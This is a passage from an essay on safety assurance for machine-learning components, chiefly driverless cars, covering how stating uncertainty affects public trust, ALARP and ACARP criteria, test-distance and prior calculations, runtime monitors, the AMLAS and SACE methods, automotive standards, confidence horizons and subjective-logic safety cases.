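Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement by 0.55. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21, while the range hardly affected it. In a later test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. The version with a range made the figure seem less certain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people. A range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not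 affect trust in its source.

These averages hide some disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, cites studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. People may also react differently to uncertainty about a machine that can run someone over than to uncertainty about an unemployment figure.

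The results still pose a problem for learned components. A developer can express an uncertain failure rate as a range, the format that reduces trust least, but it often has no number for kinds of failure it hasn't foreseen and must describe that uncertainty in words. So the most candid acknowledgement may reduce trust the most. Some of that loss would be deserved, though, because anyone who believed that the testers had found every problem trusted the system too much.

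The worry about attackers is better founded. Four of the six Finnish developers counted security threats as part of unpredictability, and published instructions for making a car mistake a pedestrian for a road sign would help an attacker. But an acknowledgement can leave those instructions out. It is enough to tell an operator that small changes to an image can fool the detector, while the exact changes can go to the assessor and to the engineers working on a repair. ACM's code already allows for this, since it includes a duty to respect confidentiality, except where the information is evidence of a violation of the law or of the code, and lists vulnerability reporting among good security practices.

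Whether to acknowledge a hazard openly is a harder question when describing it also shows people how to cause it. Someone who learns that a driverless car may enter a coned-off lane could set out traffic cones to trigger the error. Security researchers commonly tell the manufacturer about such a flaw first and the public once a repair exists. But repairing a learned component may take months, and in the meantime everyone near the cars is exposed to the same error at real roadworks. The company can protect people from both accidents and pranks by keeping the cars away from roadworks until then. If it won't do that, keeping the hazard secret mostly protects the company.

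Companies also fear that an admission will be used against them in court. The fear is reasonable and explains why so many notices are vague, but it doesn't show that nobody is owed the information. A lawyer's advice to say less serves the company's interests, while the duty, if there is one, is owed to other people. The fear does affect how a duty should work in practice, because firms that voluntarily admit what they don't know are at a disadvantage to firms that stay silent. Requiring every developer to make the same statement, in a set form and before release, would remove most of that disadvantage.

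## What it means for assurance to be weaker

A company that has openly listed what it cannot predict may ask for something in return, namely permission to release its system on weaker assurance than the public would otherwise expect. The answer depends on what exactly the company wants to weaken. Suppose a regulator sets this standard for a driverless car:

> The car has at most one collision per 3.85 million km. Before release, the company must show this with 95% confidence, by driving on public roads, to an assessor it does not control.

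The company could ask for a limit of two collisions over the same distance, which is a higher tolerated risk. It could keep the original limit and ask for 50% confidence. It could offer simulations or near misses instead of road driving, which are less direct evidence. It could propose to gather the evidence from passengers' journeys after release. Or it could have its own staff review the results, which would make the review less independent.

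People call all five of these changes weaker assurance, but only a change to the limit openly alters how safe the car has to be. The others affect how well anyone knows whether the car meets the limit. Engineers distinguish a system's integrity, which they typically specify as a failure rate, from its assurance, which is the confidence that the system achieves that rate (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010, *Software safety*).

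### How much risk to tolerate

The usual criterion in Britain is ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a second radar would cost a fleet £2 million and prevent £1 million worth of injuries, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. ALARP may still require it, because British law sets no exact multiple and a cost of twice the benefit may not count as grossly more. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) calls this a legal requirement for all safety-related systems and discusses common difficulties in interpreting it.

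NCC Group (2026), a British security company, traces the safety case to the inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Offshore operators must now submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major hazards and that the risks to people are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Other criteria compare a new system with what it replaces. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) requires the new system to be at least as good overall. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) suggests that GAMAB could be used for automated driving where data on the old system exist. Positive risk balance, a term from the debate about driverless cars, requires the new technology to prevent more harm than it causes, usually compared with human drivers.

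Suppose human drivers in some region would kill 100 people a year and driverless cars would kill 80. The cars pass both comparative tests, but they fail ALARP if a cheap part would cut deaths to 40. The comparative tests also compare only total deaths, so the cars could pass even if they killed more cyclists than human drivers did. A company can therefore get a higher risk tolerated, without asking for it, by choosing which criterion to apply.

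### How much confidence to require

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly extract four principles about software and one about confidence from the main safety standards. They call these the "4+1" principles and illustrate the four software principles with accidents and faults.

Engineers must first define safety requirements that address how the software could contribute to hazards. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, register a single keystroke as several, a hazard that engineers can easily miss if they require only that the software be "correct".

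Engineers must then preserve the intent of the requirements as they work out the details. In 1993 an Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and failed to slow down in time, and two people died. Its designers had wanted the spoilers and thrust reversers to work only on the ground. They defined "on the ground" as weight on both main landing legs or, for the spoilers alone, a wheel speed above 72 knots. The aircraft touched down on one leg, and the wheel slid on the wet runway instead of spinning, so the software delayed the spoilers and reversers, as its detailed requirements specified.

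The software must also satisfy its requirements. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software treated a brief false signal from the touchdown sensors as a landing and shut down the descent engines too early. Testers had not adequately checked for such signals. Finally, engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design introduces. In 2005 the autopilot of a Boeing 777 behaved dangerously after take-off from Perth. A backup accelerometer had failed, and the software resumed using one that had failed four years earlier, because a restart had erased the record of that earlier fault.

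Learned components cause trouble under all four. Burton and McDermid expect complex automated systems will inevitably retain some unknown conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, so the list of hazards will be incomplete. The intent can get lost because engineers often have to measure a stand-in for the property they want. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* reports that the industry had not agreed on which methods suffice to evaluate a learned component's performance. As for hazards in the design itself, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how a system works inside, but nobody has that understanding of a large neural network.

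The "+1" principle is that confidence in the other four principles should match the software's contribution to risk. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer is the only means of controlling the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw, so its makers needed the highest level of confidence and used threefold redundancy and mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. The assessors judged the two unlikely to fail together, so they could accept less evidence about the computerised system.

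A developer can use the same reasoning for a learned component. If a radar detects most of the pedestrians that a vision network misses, the network needs less assurance, without any reduction in assurance for the car as a whole. This works only if the radar and the network rarely fail in the same conditions. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) similarly proposes setting an expected degree of confidence for each important property of a project, based on the software's purpose. Under either proposal, a developer cannot lower the requirement merely because confidence is hard to obtain, so a pedestrian detector with no backup needs the same confidence even if nobody can predict its mistakes.

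### What lower confidence adds to the risk

The cost of lower confidence is easiest to see in a calculation. Suppose a test fleet drives n km without a collision. If collisions are independent of one another and occur at a constant rate of r per km, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−rn). To claim confidence C, the company has to drive far enough that a car exactly at the limit would have had only a 1 − C chance of a clean run:

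n = −ln(1 − C) × 3.85 million km

The test would be about 11.5 million km long for 95% confidence and 2.7 million km for 50%. Requiring only 50% would shorten it by more than three-quarters. But a car with twice the permitted collision rate has a one in four chance of passing the shorter test, compared with one in 400 for the longer one.

To calculate the expected collision rate of a car that has passed, an assessor also needs a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the expected rate after n kilometres without a collision is 1/n per kilometre. Over 385 million km of service, the limit would allow 100 collisions. The expected number is 33 if the car passed the longer test and 144 if it passed the shorter one.

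At 50% confidence, the true rate is as likely to be above the limit as below it. The average is still above the limit because the rate can't fall below zero but could be several times the limit. Lower confidence therefore adds expected risk, even if the limit stays the same. Longer testing catches more unsafe cars, which the company can then repair or withdraw, but it doesn't make a given car safer. It also fails some safe ones. A car ten times safer than the limit requires would fail the longer test about a quarter of the time.

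Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, found the same effect with a different model, for the probability that a protection system fails when called on. The assessor's best guess was always 3 in 1,000, but the assessor's confidence in it varied. The average failure probability was 4 in 1,000 when the assessor had little doubt and 10 in 1,000 when the assessor had a lot.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety-critical system. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90% confident that the system would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet the average failure probability implied by their answers was about one in 100.

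Bloomfield and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound that doesn't require a full prior. Suppose an expert has doubt x that a system's failure probability is below y. In the worst case, the system always fails if the doubt is justified, so the chance of failure on the next demand is at most x + y − xy. An expert who is 99% confident in a figure of 1 in 10,000 can therefore guarantee only about 1 in 100, because the 1% doubt is a hundred times larger than the claimed failure probability. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this is unforgiving.

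Their remedy is to complement ALARP with ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". A study of computers in the British nuclear industry had recommended ACARP, but nobody had adopted it by 2007. The calculations above make a good case for it. If gaining confidence lowers the expected harm, ALARP already requires a company to keep gaining confidence until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

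### Does the result survive a better prior?

The test-distance formula assumes that the car stays the same, that the test roads resemble the roads it will use, and that the company notices every collision. Learned components make these assumptions less reliable, since a software update can change the car's behaviour and more night driving can change its failure rate. The formula also assumes a flat prior, which is the easiest assumption to attack. This prior treats a failure rate of ten times the limit as no less plausible than a rate at the limit, and few companies would put a car on the road if they believed that.

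Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for RAND made calculations of this kind famous. Their benchmark was the death rate with human drivers in the United States in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths in total). Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. Showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Waymo had passed 170 million by the end of 2025, so the smaller figure no longer looks unattainable. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the formula for the test distance needed without a death, because that formula doesn't use the approximation.

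Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replace the full prior with one belief that an assessor might be able to defend. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is at least 100 times safer than the limit requires. This belief might rest on a simple backup system that has no learned parts and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues then consider every prior consistent with the belief and use the one that gives the worst result. For the RAND benchmark, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

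They also quote a formula for the worst-case expected rate. For the collision limit of one per 3.85 million km, it gives these results:

| Belief before the test | Expected rate after 2.7 million clean km | Expected rate after 11.5 million clean km |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 1.4 times the limit | 0.33 times the limit |
| 10% confident the car is 100 times safer than the limit | At most 1.6 times | At most 0.38 times |
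| 90% confident the car is 100 times safer than the limit | At most 0.07 times | At most 0.02 times |

So the result holds only in part. With strong prior evidence, the expected rate is far below the limit even after the shorter test. The worst-case rate is still about three times as high as after the longer test, but both rates are small. The shorter test now gives almost 95% confidence that the car meets the limit, compared with 50% under the formula for clean runs alone, so a company in this position that drives fewer kilometres is not asking for lower confidence.

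The result then depends on where the 90% comes from. A statement that the learned component is unpredictable can't justify that figure. If anything, it is a reason to choose a lower one, unless the company can point to a backup or other protection that works despite the unpredictability. An assessor also has to redo the calculation for each question, because a prior that is cautious for one question can be too optimistic for another, as Zhao and colleagues show.

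### Less direct evidence

Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that nobody can judge whether evidence is sufficient without knowing which claim it is meant to support. Whether evidence is direct also depends on the claim. For example, a count of near misses is direct evidence about near misses but indirect evidence about collisions.

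*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) uses near misses in this way, with field data from Volvo Cars. It uses the "brake threat number", which compares the braking a car needs to avoid a collision with the braking it has available. At a value of 1, the car has no margin left. The paper estimates the chance of reaching 1 from the pattern of high values below it, using a branch of statistics called extreme value theory. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

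Near misses are much more common than collisions, so a short test can yield plenty of data on them. Using that data to estimate collision risk requires an additional premise, that collisions are simply more extreme near misses. This is plausible for a car that tends to brake late, because it will also have many close calls, but doubtful for a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all, because it may have few close calls before it hits someone. A large amount of indirect evidence can therefore give more confidence than a small amount of direct evidence, provided the company has separate support for the premise that links the indirect evidence to the safety claim.

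### Evidence gathered after release

Aviation has always relied partly on evidence from service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that catastrophic failures of an airliner must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show this. When a new airliner enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first few aircraft and the first few months. Experience from that period then supports confidence in the next. The makers also have strong grounds for confidence before the first flight, because they understand the design and have analysed it.

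Suppose the company lacks such grounds but releases the car after it passes the 2.7 million km test, planning to collect the remaining 8.9 million km with passengers on board. A thousand taxis driving 300 km a day would need about a month. With the flat prior, they have only a 23% chance of finishing without a collision. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright discuss giving a system a provisional rating and raising it after a period of operation, but they add that the risk analysis must account for the period of greater risk.

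Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal under which a company would submit a safety case before release, and an in-use regulator would then compare the accident rate with the target and act if the rate was too high. They see an advantage in avoiding the problem of evaluating residual risk before deployment, but this also means that the public bears the risk before anyone has evaluated it.

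Faster detection shortens that period. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung used a fictional development project to compare two ways of detecting that a company had released an unsafe function. Monitoring near misses exposed people to much less risk than waiting to count accidents. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a method for updating confidence in a safety case's argument while the system operates. Evidence of this kind strengthens assurance when a company adds it to the evidence it had before release, and makes assurance weaker only when it replaces that earlier evidence.

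### Less independent review

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly list independence first among the factors that determine how far to trust a piece of evidence, ahead of the people, methods, audits and tools involved. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the independent assessor's task as reviewing the developer's case, if necessary by commissioning separate analyses, so the assessor doesn't have to repeat the whole test.

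Small judgements can greatly affect the result. Suppose the test car had one collision in its 11.5 million km, when another driver ran into it after it braked sharply. If the company counts this as the car's collision, its confidence that the car meets the limit is 80%. If it blames the other driver and leaves the collision out, its confidence is 95%. Either decision may be honest, but a company that wants to launch next month has a reason to prefer the second, which makes it a poor judge of which is right.

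### A narrower claim

A company can also narrow its safety claim without weakening the assurance. It might claim only that its car is safe in one city, in daylight and below 45 mph, while keeping the same limit on risk, the same confidence and the same independent assessor. The assurance may well be stronger, because some tasks are much easier to assure than others. Burton and McDermid give the example of recognising traffic signs for a speed warning, which involves less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians for automated driving in a city. Strigini (2025) similarly notes that formally stating the argument for a probabilistic claim can show that a bold claim is outlandish, while a more modest one may be provable.

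The evidence has to match the narrower claim, though. If the company collected its 11.5 million km evenly across ten cities and now wants to operate in only one of them, the driving in that city gives 26% confidence. The driving in the other nine counts only if the company can argue that those cities are similar or harder to drive in.

A narrow claim can also become a weak one when the company expands. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. Given strong prior evidence, this is enough for 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver there. If the company wants to enter a second city and is certain that the car will be no less safe there, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% confident of this, it needs another 19 million miles without a death in the new city, and if it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

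## Assurance methods for components that cannot be fully predicted

A company that limits its autonomous car to daylight driving in one city still has to make it safe there, even though nobody can predict the learned component's next mistake. Engineers can keep the car away from conditions it handles badly, add components that catch its mistakes, or intervene while it is driving. They also need methods for gathering evidence and judging how much confidence it supports.

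### Restricting the operational design domain

Engineers first measure how the component performs in each condition. They then exclude the conditions in which it fails too often or for which they have too little data, and equip the car to detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) supports the measurement step by estimating failure probabilities separately for each driving situation.

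For the vision network that misses one pedestrian in 100 at night, banning night driving would cut the overall miss rate from about 41 in 10,000 to the daytime rate of one in 10,000, without any change to the network.

Restricting a system's use can also remove whole kinds of failure. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road, works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The car will rarely meet a cyclist turning left there, and at 60 km/h it has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 120 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind the system.

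The restriction does not make any single case more predictable, and its effect on the miss rate depends on how reliably the car stays within the boundary. If the car is slow to recognise dusk and meets 1% of its pedestrians after dark, the miss rate doubles to about two in 10,000. Recognising the boundary may also require a learned component, as it did for the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes.

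Conditions inside the boundary also change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for these changes with software that flags inputs unlike the training data. This software can't catch every error, because the network may also misread an image that resembles the training data.

### Redundancy and voting

Werling and colleagues explain redundancy with a simplified car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar. It brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian, so one sensor's mistake can neither prevent braking nor cause it.

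In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. With a flat prior, the estimated chance of a miss is the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of encounters plus two. That gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is

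p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

A company that tested only the complete car, without using knowledge of its design, would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as much data.

The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, freezing spray blinds all three sensors. The chance of failing to brake is then about 11 in 100,000, ten times the estimate, and a test with 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first analysis, and their framework includes a separate study of dependent performance.

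Learned components make independence harder to achieve. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that neural networks doing the same vision task tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, even when their training data and designs are kept separate. Giving the networks data from different sensors reduced this tendency but did not remove it. Redundancy therefore lowers the failure rate, but engineers can calculate by how much only if they know which conditions make several sensors fail at once.

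### Runtime monitors and fallback manoeuvres

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a system in operation and limits or stops it if it breaches a set condition. The simplest monitors cap an output. In a lane-keeping system, ordinary code can limit the steering force without using any information about the road, and the driver can correct any milder errors. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cap that blocks sudden large changes in the commands to a drone's propellers.

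More elaborate designs have three parts. A "doer" proposes an action, a "checker" tests it against a safety condition, and a "fallback" takes over if the action fails the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) discusses this arrangement for driverless cars.

Monitoring is the only one of these methods that directly addresses the single case. Engineers can't predict the next propeller command, but they know it will stay under the cap. However, a cap on steering doesn't help when a car has failed to detect a pedestrian and is driving smoothly towards her. A monitor could catch that error only if it had information that she was there. Habli and colleagues point out the same difficulty with monitoring an image classifier, because nobody supplies the right answer for comparison during operation.

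The fallback also has to be safe. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the taxi over, dragging her forward. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, but the software selected that response based on its own misclassification of the crash.

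According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), a monitor also doesn't make it easier to prove statistically that a car is safe. A monitor's effectiveness depends on which mistakes the car makes. A monitor that catches 99% of one network's errors may catch only half of the next version's if retraining has mainly removed the errors that were easy to catch.

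### AMLAS and SACE

Engineers also need an orderly way to show that a learned component meets its safety requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set one out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

1. The team decides what the component must contribute to the safety of the whole system. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position.
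2. The team turns this into something measurable. A box that the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
3. The team specifies, collects and checks the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Developers train the model and test it.
5. The team verifies the model against the safety requirements.
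6. Engineers install the model in the system and test it there.

At the end of each stage, the team enters its evidence into a template argument, and the completed templates form the component's safety case. If the team finds a problem at one stage, it can return to any earlier one, including the requirements.

Habli and colleagues report results of this approach for a learned program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can harm patients. Doctors had made large changes in 3% of 2,160 cases, whereas the program would have made them in 35%. The engineers retrained the program with a penalty for large changes and with information about how the dose was changing. The retrained program would have made large changes in 8% of the same cases.

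That is a big improvement, though it is still more than twice the doctors' rate. It was possible because someone had identified sudden dose changes as a hazard. AMLAS helps a team bound the rate of a failure it has foreseen, but a harmful pattern nobody has thought of will not appear in the requirements, the penalty or the tests. The guidance covers only learned components, mainly those trained on labelled examples before release, and takes the system's own safety requirements as given.

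Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole system. In its eight stages, the team describes the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios, and derives requirements for operating safely inside and outside that context.

Habli and colleagues illustrate such requirements with a satellite that detects wildfires. The alert service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, inform the emergency services within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area. It must produce no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The team can then work out how much of each requirement the onboard neural network must meet.

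*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as suited to "complex but known design domains". The domain must be known because the safety argument depends on having found all the hazardous scenarios. The SACE template therefore requires a separate argument justifying confidence that the list of scenarios is complete, but it provides less help with completing the list. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), SACE encourages simulated testing that covers the range of scenarios but gives little guidance on how to do it.

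### The automotive standards

Car makers have to fit these methods around several international standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, meaning departures from what the specification requires. In an example from Werling and colleagues, engineers who follow the standard will not look for the dangers of potholes if the specification doesn't mention bad road surfaces. The standard also calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which they can't do for a perception system that will always miss the occasional pedestrian.

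ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a working camera being blinded by low sun. Engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system to deal with known hazards, test it to find unknown ones, and keep looking after release. This addresses unforeseen kinds of failure more directly than ISO 26262 does. Engineers still can't count the scenarios they haven't found, but they could use a method like that of Li and colleagues to bound how often new ones will appear.

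Werling and colleagues' main complaint about ISO 21448 is that it is vague about how to derive numerical requirements for components. For cars that drive without constant supervision, the standard suggests starting from an acceptable risk for the whole car and working out the performance each component needs. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two standards to machine learning and puts more emphasis on data and tools, but Werling and colleagues object that it expects users to have derived the component requirements already. The three-sensor calculation is an example of such a derivation, connecting a miss rate of a few in 1,000 per sensor to a failure rate of about one in 100,000 for the car.

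ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system as a whole.

Compliance with a standard doesn't in itself establish a failure rate. Bishop and colleagues contrast how two groups of regulators handle this. Western civil aviation regulators require evidence that a software's makers followed high-quality practices, but not statistical proof that it is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production and also independent checks, including statistical testing. The British approach seems better suited to learned components, because an assessor can infer less from good practice when nobody wrote the function being assessed.

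### Widening release on the strength of safe operation

Many companies release a system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues use a period of safe operation to calculate how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. They call this distance the confidence horizon, and they calculate it instead of trying to prove a failure rate per kilometre.

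Suppose that before release, an assessor is 90% confident that the car has no design fault that could cause a mishap. If there is such a fault, the assessor has no idea how often it will cause one. The fleet drives one million km without a mishap, and the company wants to drive another five million.

The method uses the most pessimistic assumption that fits these facts. A fault that often causes mishaps would probably have caused one already, and an extremely rare one would probably cause none in the next five million km. The worst fault lies in between, with a 69% chance of causing no mishap in the first million km and a 16% chance of causing none in the next five million. After a first million km without a mishap, the probability that the car has this fault falls from 10% to 7.1%. The chance of a mishap in the next five million km is therefore 7.1% × 84%, or about 6%, so the assessor can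 be at least 94% confident that there will be none.

In general, if P is the prior confidence that there is no fault and the company wants to drive k times as far as it already has, the confidence is the lowest value of

(P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

where x, the chance that a fault would have stayed hidden so far, can be anything from 0 to 1. Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior confidence an assessor needs:

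| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who starts out fairly doubtful can still reach high confidence for a small extension, but for a hundredfold extension the assessor must have almost all of that confidence before the first journey.

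A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has operated safely for one year can continue for five more. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, and the horizon after one year is only √6 − 1, or about 1.45 years. After five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years, but doubling production at that point would cut it to 5.8.

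The company can limit such drops by expanding in steps. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate for two years, then ten more join each month, and the horizon drops to 10 months. If only three join each month for the first year of production, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

One advantage of this method over those that start from a list of hazards is that its calculation includes every mishap, even of a kind nobody foresaw. But it does not identify those unforeseen kinds of failure, and it applies only under strict conditions.

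The first problem is justifying the prior. An assessor may reasonably start with substantial confidence that a self-driving truck in a mine has no dangerous fault, if it has a simple safety monitor that engineers have checked thoroughly. Bishop and colleagues do not expect that level of confidence for cars in ordinary traffic. The assessor could instead start with confidence that the failure probability is below a small bound, such as one in 1,000 per trip. But then the conservative calculation never gives a failure probability lower than one in 1,000, even after a billion trips without a mishap, unless the company provides other evidence.

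A single mishap also invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe car should have no mishaps, but a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is safe enough. Past operation, like testing before release, has to resemble future operation, and one test car can't sample every region where a national fleet will drive.

Software updates cause the same difficulty, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that lets an assessor use the earlier record if there is good reason to believe that the change was an improvement. With a learned component, though, that belief needs its own evidence. (Whether the public should bear the risk while the fleet expands is an ethical question, which the calculation leaves open.)

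### Safety cases that state their own doubts

Every prior in these calculations comes from an assessment made before operation, which can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. One response is to include the reasons for doubt in the safety case.

Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case a defeater. If the team claims that its test images represent the roads, a reviewer might object that none of them shows a horse-drawn carriage. The team can then collect images of carriages, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt in the case and explain why it is tolerable. Safety cases built through this exchange of argument and counter-argument are called dialectical. The exchange is central to Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers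 actively search for defeaters and accept the case only when no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

Stating doubt about a safety claim can also prompt engineers to look for evidence for a backup claim, which they have no reason to do if they treat the main claim as certain. Strigini considers an engineer who is 90% confident that a system fails once in ten million missions. If the failure probability is one in 100 when the engineer is wrong, the overall probability is about one in 1,000. But the safety analysis may contain facts that support a backup claim, such as that the probability is at most one in 10,000 even if the main argument is wrong. If that claim is secure, the overall probability falls to about one in 100,000.

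Written defeaters are blunt, because they either refute a claim or leave it standing. Subjective logic allows for degrees. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successful tests and s failures, the usual formulas are:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Under Subjective Logic's formulas, nine successes and one failure give 75% belief, 8% disbelief and 17% uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* applies these formulas to a network that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives 95.6% belief, 4.3% disbelief and less than 0.1% uncertainty.

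Engineers can then carry these opinions up through the safety case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides rules for each type of link between claims. Its treatment of assumptions can be illustrated with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a claim is 99% likely to be true if the test data are representative and 50% likely if they are not. If the engineers are 90% confident that the data are representative, their confidence in the claim should be 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 94%. A conventional diagram would show the assumption beside the claim, but not how much it lowers confidence in the claim.

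Confidence can also change during operation. In the cone example, a monitor counts the cones that the network misses in each frame. Confidence grows slowly while the misses stay below a threshold, and drops at once when they exceed it. The drop is deliberately larger than under standard probability theory, in which one bad result after thousands of good ones makes little difference. The experiment took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is available to the monitor. On a real road, the monitor would need another way to detect misses.

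### When a stated doubt changes the decision

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to judge whether test results show that a learned component meets its safety requirements. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse what causes uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous AI systems. They propose extensions to conventional assurance that could narrow the resulting gaps. An example with invented figures shows how stating such uncertainty can change a decision.

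Suppose a component must find at least 98% of the objects it should find (a recall of at least 98%). In 40,000 tests it fails 200 times, so its measured recall is 99.5%. With so many tests, sampling error is small. The lower 95% confidence bound is about 99.4%, so on these figures the component passes easily.

But some of the labels may be wrong, and the data may not represent the conditions of use. The engineers therefore don't fully trust the test results, and move about 1.5% of their opinion into uncertainty. By default, subjective logic divides uncertainty evenly between success and failure, which lowers the expected recall to 98.76%, still above the target.

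The lower confidence bound falls much further, because the doubt leaves an uncertainty of 1.5%, which is what an engineer would have after about 130 tests instead of 40,000. The lower 95% bound is now about 97%, so the component fails.

Another 40,000 tests with the same labels on the same roads would change almost nothing. The engineers have to check the labels or collect data from the conditions they left out. This kind of acknowledgement can block a release, but it also identifies the work that would allow one.

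The method also depends on engineers choosing the uncertainty figure honestly. If they had moved only 0.5% into uncertainty, the lower bound would have been about 98.4% and the component would have passed. No formula determines whether 0.5% or 1.5% is right, so a company eager to release could acknowledge its doubts and still choose a figure too small to change the outcome. An independent assessor therefore needs to see the reasons for the figure as well as the result.

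### General-purpose agents

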